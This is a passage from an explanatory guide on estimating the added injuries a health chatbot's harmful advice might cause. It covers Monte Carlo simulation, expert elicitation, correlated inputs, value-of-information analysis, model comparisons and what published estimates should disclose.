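To do this, the analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution, which describes how likely each value is. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the added injuries, and repeats this thousands of times. The method is called Monte Carlo simulation. One convenient choice is the PERT distribution, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses for some of its inputs. It needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and its mean is:

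mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

This gives a mean uptake of (30 + 240 + 75) ÷ 6 = 57.5% and a mean chance of injury of (0.5 + 8 + 5) ÷ 6 = 2.25%. If the two inputs are independent, the mean number of added injuries is 9,600 × (57.5% − 25%) × 2.25% ≈ 70. The middle 90% of the simulated results run from about 26 to 130, and about 18% of all the results are above 100.

This range is still too narrow, because it treats the baseline and the number of people who receive harmful advice as fixed. A PERT distribution also excludes everything beyond its end points, so the simulation can never produce an 8% chance of injury. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that its own three-point estimates probably understate the total when extreme outcomes make up much of the risk, and recommends modelling those outcomes separately.

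### Asking experts for the inputs

When there are no data for an input, analysts can ask experts for a distribution, which is called expert elicitation. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 sets of guidelines and recommended a standard procedure. At least five experts give their estimates individually, see feedback and can then revise. The analyst fits a distribution to each expert's answers, averages the distributions with equal weights, and records the experts' reasons. Bojke and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for many of these choices.

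The questions should be about things an expert could observe. "Of 100 pregnant women whom a chatbot wrongly tells that ibuprofen is safe, how many will take it within a week?" is better than a question about an odds ratio. Under the IDEA protocol, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* follows, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. An expert who is 80% sure that uptake is between 30% and 75% thinks there is a 20% chance that it isn't, so those values should not be the minimum and maximum of a PERT distribution.

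Experts can also confuse differences between people with their own uncertainty. Someone who says that the chance of injury is "anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on the patient" has described how the risk varies between patients. The estimate needs the average chance across all patients and how far off that average might be.

Choosing the experts is difficult too. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, recommends including behavioural scientists. A pharmacologist may know how often a drug causes injury without knowing how often people obey a chatbot. But *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* notes that, in many fields, experience and reputation don't predict who makes good estimates under uncertainty. The researchers who wrongly predicted the direction of the algorithm effect in Logg's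 experiment, for example, were specialists in judgment and decision making.

One remedy is Cooke's protocol, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Bojke and colleagues prefer equal weights and doubt that organisers could score experts this way in their field. Scoring should be easier for estimates of uptake, because the organisers can use unpublished results from experiments on advice as test questions.

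The analyst should also keep disagreement between experts in the estimate. Suppose four experts put the chance of injury at 1% and a fifth puts it at 6%. Their answers average 2%, which gives the original 67 added injuries. Keeping the answers separate gives an 80% chance of 34 added injuries and a 20% chance of 202, which might lead to a different decision.

Eliciting estimates from experts is slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that one risk model took experts up to a month of part-time work, and it also tried using language models in their place. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. A language model's estimate of how often people follow language models' advice needs checking against experiments with people before anyone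 uses it.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

The simulation treated uptake and the chance of injury as independent, which may be wrong. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the chatbot's most common mistake is recommending wrong doses or poor exercise plans. Wrong doses are easy to follow and injure many of the people who follow them, while fewer people follow poor exercise plans and a smaller share of them are hurt. Uptake and the chance of injury would then both be high or both be low, depending on which mistake is more common.

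| Relationship between uptake and chance of injury | Mean added injuries | Middle 90% of results | Chance of more than 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rise and fall together | 77 | 17 to 161 | About 5% |
| They are independent | 70 | 26 to 130 | About 1% |
| One rises as the other falls | 64 | 42 to 73 | 0% |

The first and last rows assume a perfect relationship, so the truth probably lies between them. The mean changes only modestly, but the chance of a very bad result is about five times as high in the first row as in the second, so a developer worried about the worst cases needs to know about the relationship.

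This problem comes from what the analyst doesn't know about the chatbot. It is separate from the earlier problem of averaging over users who differ in vulnerability, and an estimate may need to correct for both.

According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume independent inputs, and the assumption is rarely justified. Modelling the relationships between inputs gets harder as a model grows, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten form 45. This is a good reason to use few inputs.

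The analyst can ask experts a conditional question, such as "If uptake turned out to be 75%, what would you expect the chance of injury to be?" The analyst can also add the type of mistake as an input that affects both uptake and the chance of injury. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, so if an expert thinks both inputs are high, they stay high together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists a more flexible tool, the copula, a function that links separate distributions. An analyst who knows nothing about the relationship can run the simulation twice, once with independent inputs and once with inputs that rise together, and report both results.

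### Which input to measure next

The simplest way to find the most important input is to vary each input in turn while keeping the others at their central values. The baseline range here is invented.

| Input | Range | Added injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injury | 0.5% to 5% | 17 to 168 |
| Wrong-advice uptake | 30% to 75% | 10 to 96 |
| Users who meet harmful advice | 0.6% to 1.4% | 42 to 98 |
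| Baseline | 15% to 40% | 38 to 86 |

Measuring the chance of injury would narrow the range most. But this method depends on where the analyst sets the end points, and it can miss effects that appear only when several inputs change at once. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) recommends calculating how much the variance of the result would fall, on average, if the analyst learned one input exactly. In the simulation with independent inputs, learning the chance of injury would reduce the variance by about 65%, and learning uptake by about 31%.

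To measure a 2% chance of injury to within half a percentage point, the developer would need to follow up about 3,000 people who had already acted on harmful advice. A trial of uptake would need about 1,300 people and could use staged advice that hurts nobody, so it may be the better first study even though it would reduce the uncertainty less.

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues also point out that, when the aim is to choose between policies, information is valuable only if it might change the choice. If the developer would release the chatbot as long as it added fewer than 300 injuries, every result from 2 to 240 leads to the same decision. If the limit is 100, the 18% chance of exceeding it could justify another study.

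### Comparing two models

The chance of injury is the most important input for the total, but it doesn't affect which of two AI models is safer if their mistakes are equally dangerous, because it multiplies both totals by the same amount. Jackson, Raman and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can produce very different estimates of the total damage and still show the same safeguard to be best.

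Sometimes the gap in error rates is so large that uptake doesn't matter either. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a doctor-led review of four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. In that review, 5% of Claude's answers were unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. These models are now out of date, but the gap is a useful example. Suppose the baseline is 25% and people follow 60% of the unsafe answers from a model with the 13% rate. In every 1,000 answers, that model adds 130 × 35% = 46 harmful actions. Even if people followed every unsafe answer from a model with the 5% rate, it would add only 50 × 75% = 38. The developer can choose that model without measuring its uptake.

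When the gap is smaller, uptake can reverse the ranking, as it did for models A and B in the first section. Suppose a rival to the health chatbot exposes 7,000 users to harmful advice instead of 9,600, but 80% of them follow it. The rival changes the behaviour of 7,000 × 55% = 3,850 people, compared with 3,360 for the original. The rival is safer only if its uptake is below 73%, so the developer should test whether it is.

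### Choosing between fewer errors and better warnings

Suppose the developer can either remove a third of the harmful answers or add warnings that reduce the uptake of those answers from 60% to 45%, but not both. The table shows what happens to the same 9,600 people under each plan.

| Plan | People who take the harmful action | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,760 | 115 |
| Better warnings | 4,320 | 86 |
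| A third fewer errors, with the chatbot declining to answer instead | 3,840 + 800 = 4,640 | 93 |
| A third fewer errors, with the chatbot giving the right answer instead | 3,840 + 160 = 4,000 | 80 |

In the last two rows, 3,200 people no longer receive harmful advice. If the chatbot declines to answer, 25% of them (800) take the harmful action anyway, as they would have without the AI. If it correctly tells them not to, and 80% of those 800 listen, 160 take it. The warnings are therefore better than refusals but worse than right answers. Multiplying errors by uptake would miss this, because it would count no harm among the 3,200.

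The warnings may also put people off sound advice. If the share of the other 990,400 users who follow it falls by one percentage point, about 9,900 fewer users will act on it. If 0.3% of those cases lead to an injury, the warnings cause 30 injuries and prevent 29.

Todkar notes that a disclaimer works only if users notice it, understand it and think it is relevant to their decision. If only half the users notice the disclaimer, uptake among those who do has to fall by 30 percentage points for average uptake to fall by 15.

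### Common faults

A reader can often spot a faulty estimate from how its inputs were measured.

| Fault | How it shows | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the uptake of sound advice for harmful advice | The source study filtered out harmful answers, or never checked whether the advice was right | 97 added injuries instead of 67, using the British trial's 75.6% |
| Treating intention as action | The source study asked what people would do and didn't follow them up | 67 instead of about 31, for an action that takes effort |
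| Using one average for all users | The estimate has a single uptake figure and a single chance of injury, with no breakdown by group | 67 instead of 86 |
| Leaving out the baseline | The source study had no group without AI, and the estimate subtracts nothing | 115 instead of 67 |
| Mixing up units | The estimate multiplies a rate per message by a number of users | 6 instead of 67, using the trial's 0.09% of messages |

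The second row shows the result if both the 60% and the 25% describe intentions. At the rates given earlier for health behaviour (53% of people who intend to act do so, as do 7% of the rest), the two figures fall to 34.6% and 18.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 16, and the added injuries fall to 31. Correcting only the uptake figure would give 18, which is too low.

The third row divides the 9,600 people into two invented groups. The 1,920 more vulnerable people have an uptake of 80% and a 6% chance of injury. The other 7,680 have an uptake of 55% and a 1% chance of injury. The average uptake is still 60%, the average chance of injury is still 2%, and the baseline is 25% in both groups, but the added injuries are 63 + 23 = 86.

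Ignoring differences between users can also hide which topics are dangerous. Fitness looked like one of the safer topics when Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's grader didn't have the users' profiles. When it did, the share of fitness conversations it rated high-risk rose from 28–38% to 55–68%, depending on the country.

### What a published estimate should disclose

Public health already has a model for this in GATHER, a set of guidelines from a working group that the World Health Organization convened. GATHER lists 18 items that published health estimates should report. *Global estimates of country health indicators* explains that these include the population, the period, the funding, the sources of data and how to get the computer code. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* stresses that following the list shows only that readers have the information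 they need to judge an estimate, not that the estimate is accurate.

An estimate of harm from AI advice also needs some other items, including a label on each input showing what kind of evidence supports it. *Psychotherapeutic Care in Austria 2026–2040* does this by separating measured values from official plans and expert assumptions. For the health chatbot, the disclosure might look like this.

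| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | An imaginary health chatbot, with an error rate borrowed from GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced |
| People and period | 1,000,000 adults, with one 20-minute conversation each |
| Definition of harmful advice | At least one message that reviewers judged potentially harmful, after an automatic filter had flagged it |
| Uptake | 60%, for wrong advice only, from short online tasks with little at stake |
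| Baseline | 25%, invented, for the same people without any AI advice |
| Chance of injury | 2%, invented, with no weighting for severity |
| Differences between users | None modelled. An invented split into two groups raises the central result to 86 |
| Result | 67 added injuries at the central values. The simulation gives a mean of 70 and a 90% range of 26 to 130 |
| Relationships between inputs | Independent in the main result. The 90% range is 17 to 161 if uptake and injury rise together |
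| Harms left out | Distress from reading an answer, and injuries to people who ignored sound advice |
| Funding, data and code | Who paid, any financial interest in the product, and where to find the calculation |

If experts supplied any of the inputs, the publication should also include the questions they were asked and each expert's answers and reasons. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a review of published elicitations, found that such details were often missing.

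The estimate should also specify which later observation would prove it wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numbers are much easier to test than words like "significantly". For example, the developer could contact a random sample of 400 people who had received harmful answers. If the estimate is right, about 240 of them will have acted on the advice. If only 120 had, uptake would be about 30%, and the central estimate would fall from 67 added injuries to about 10.
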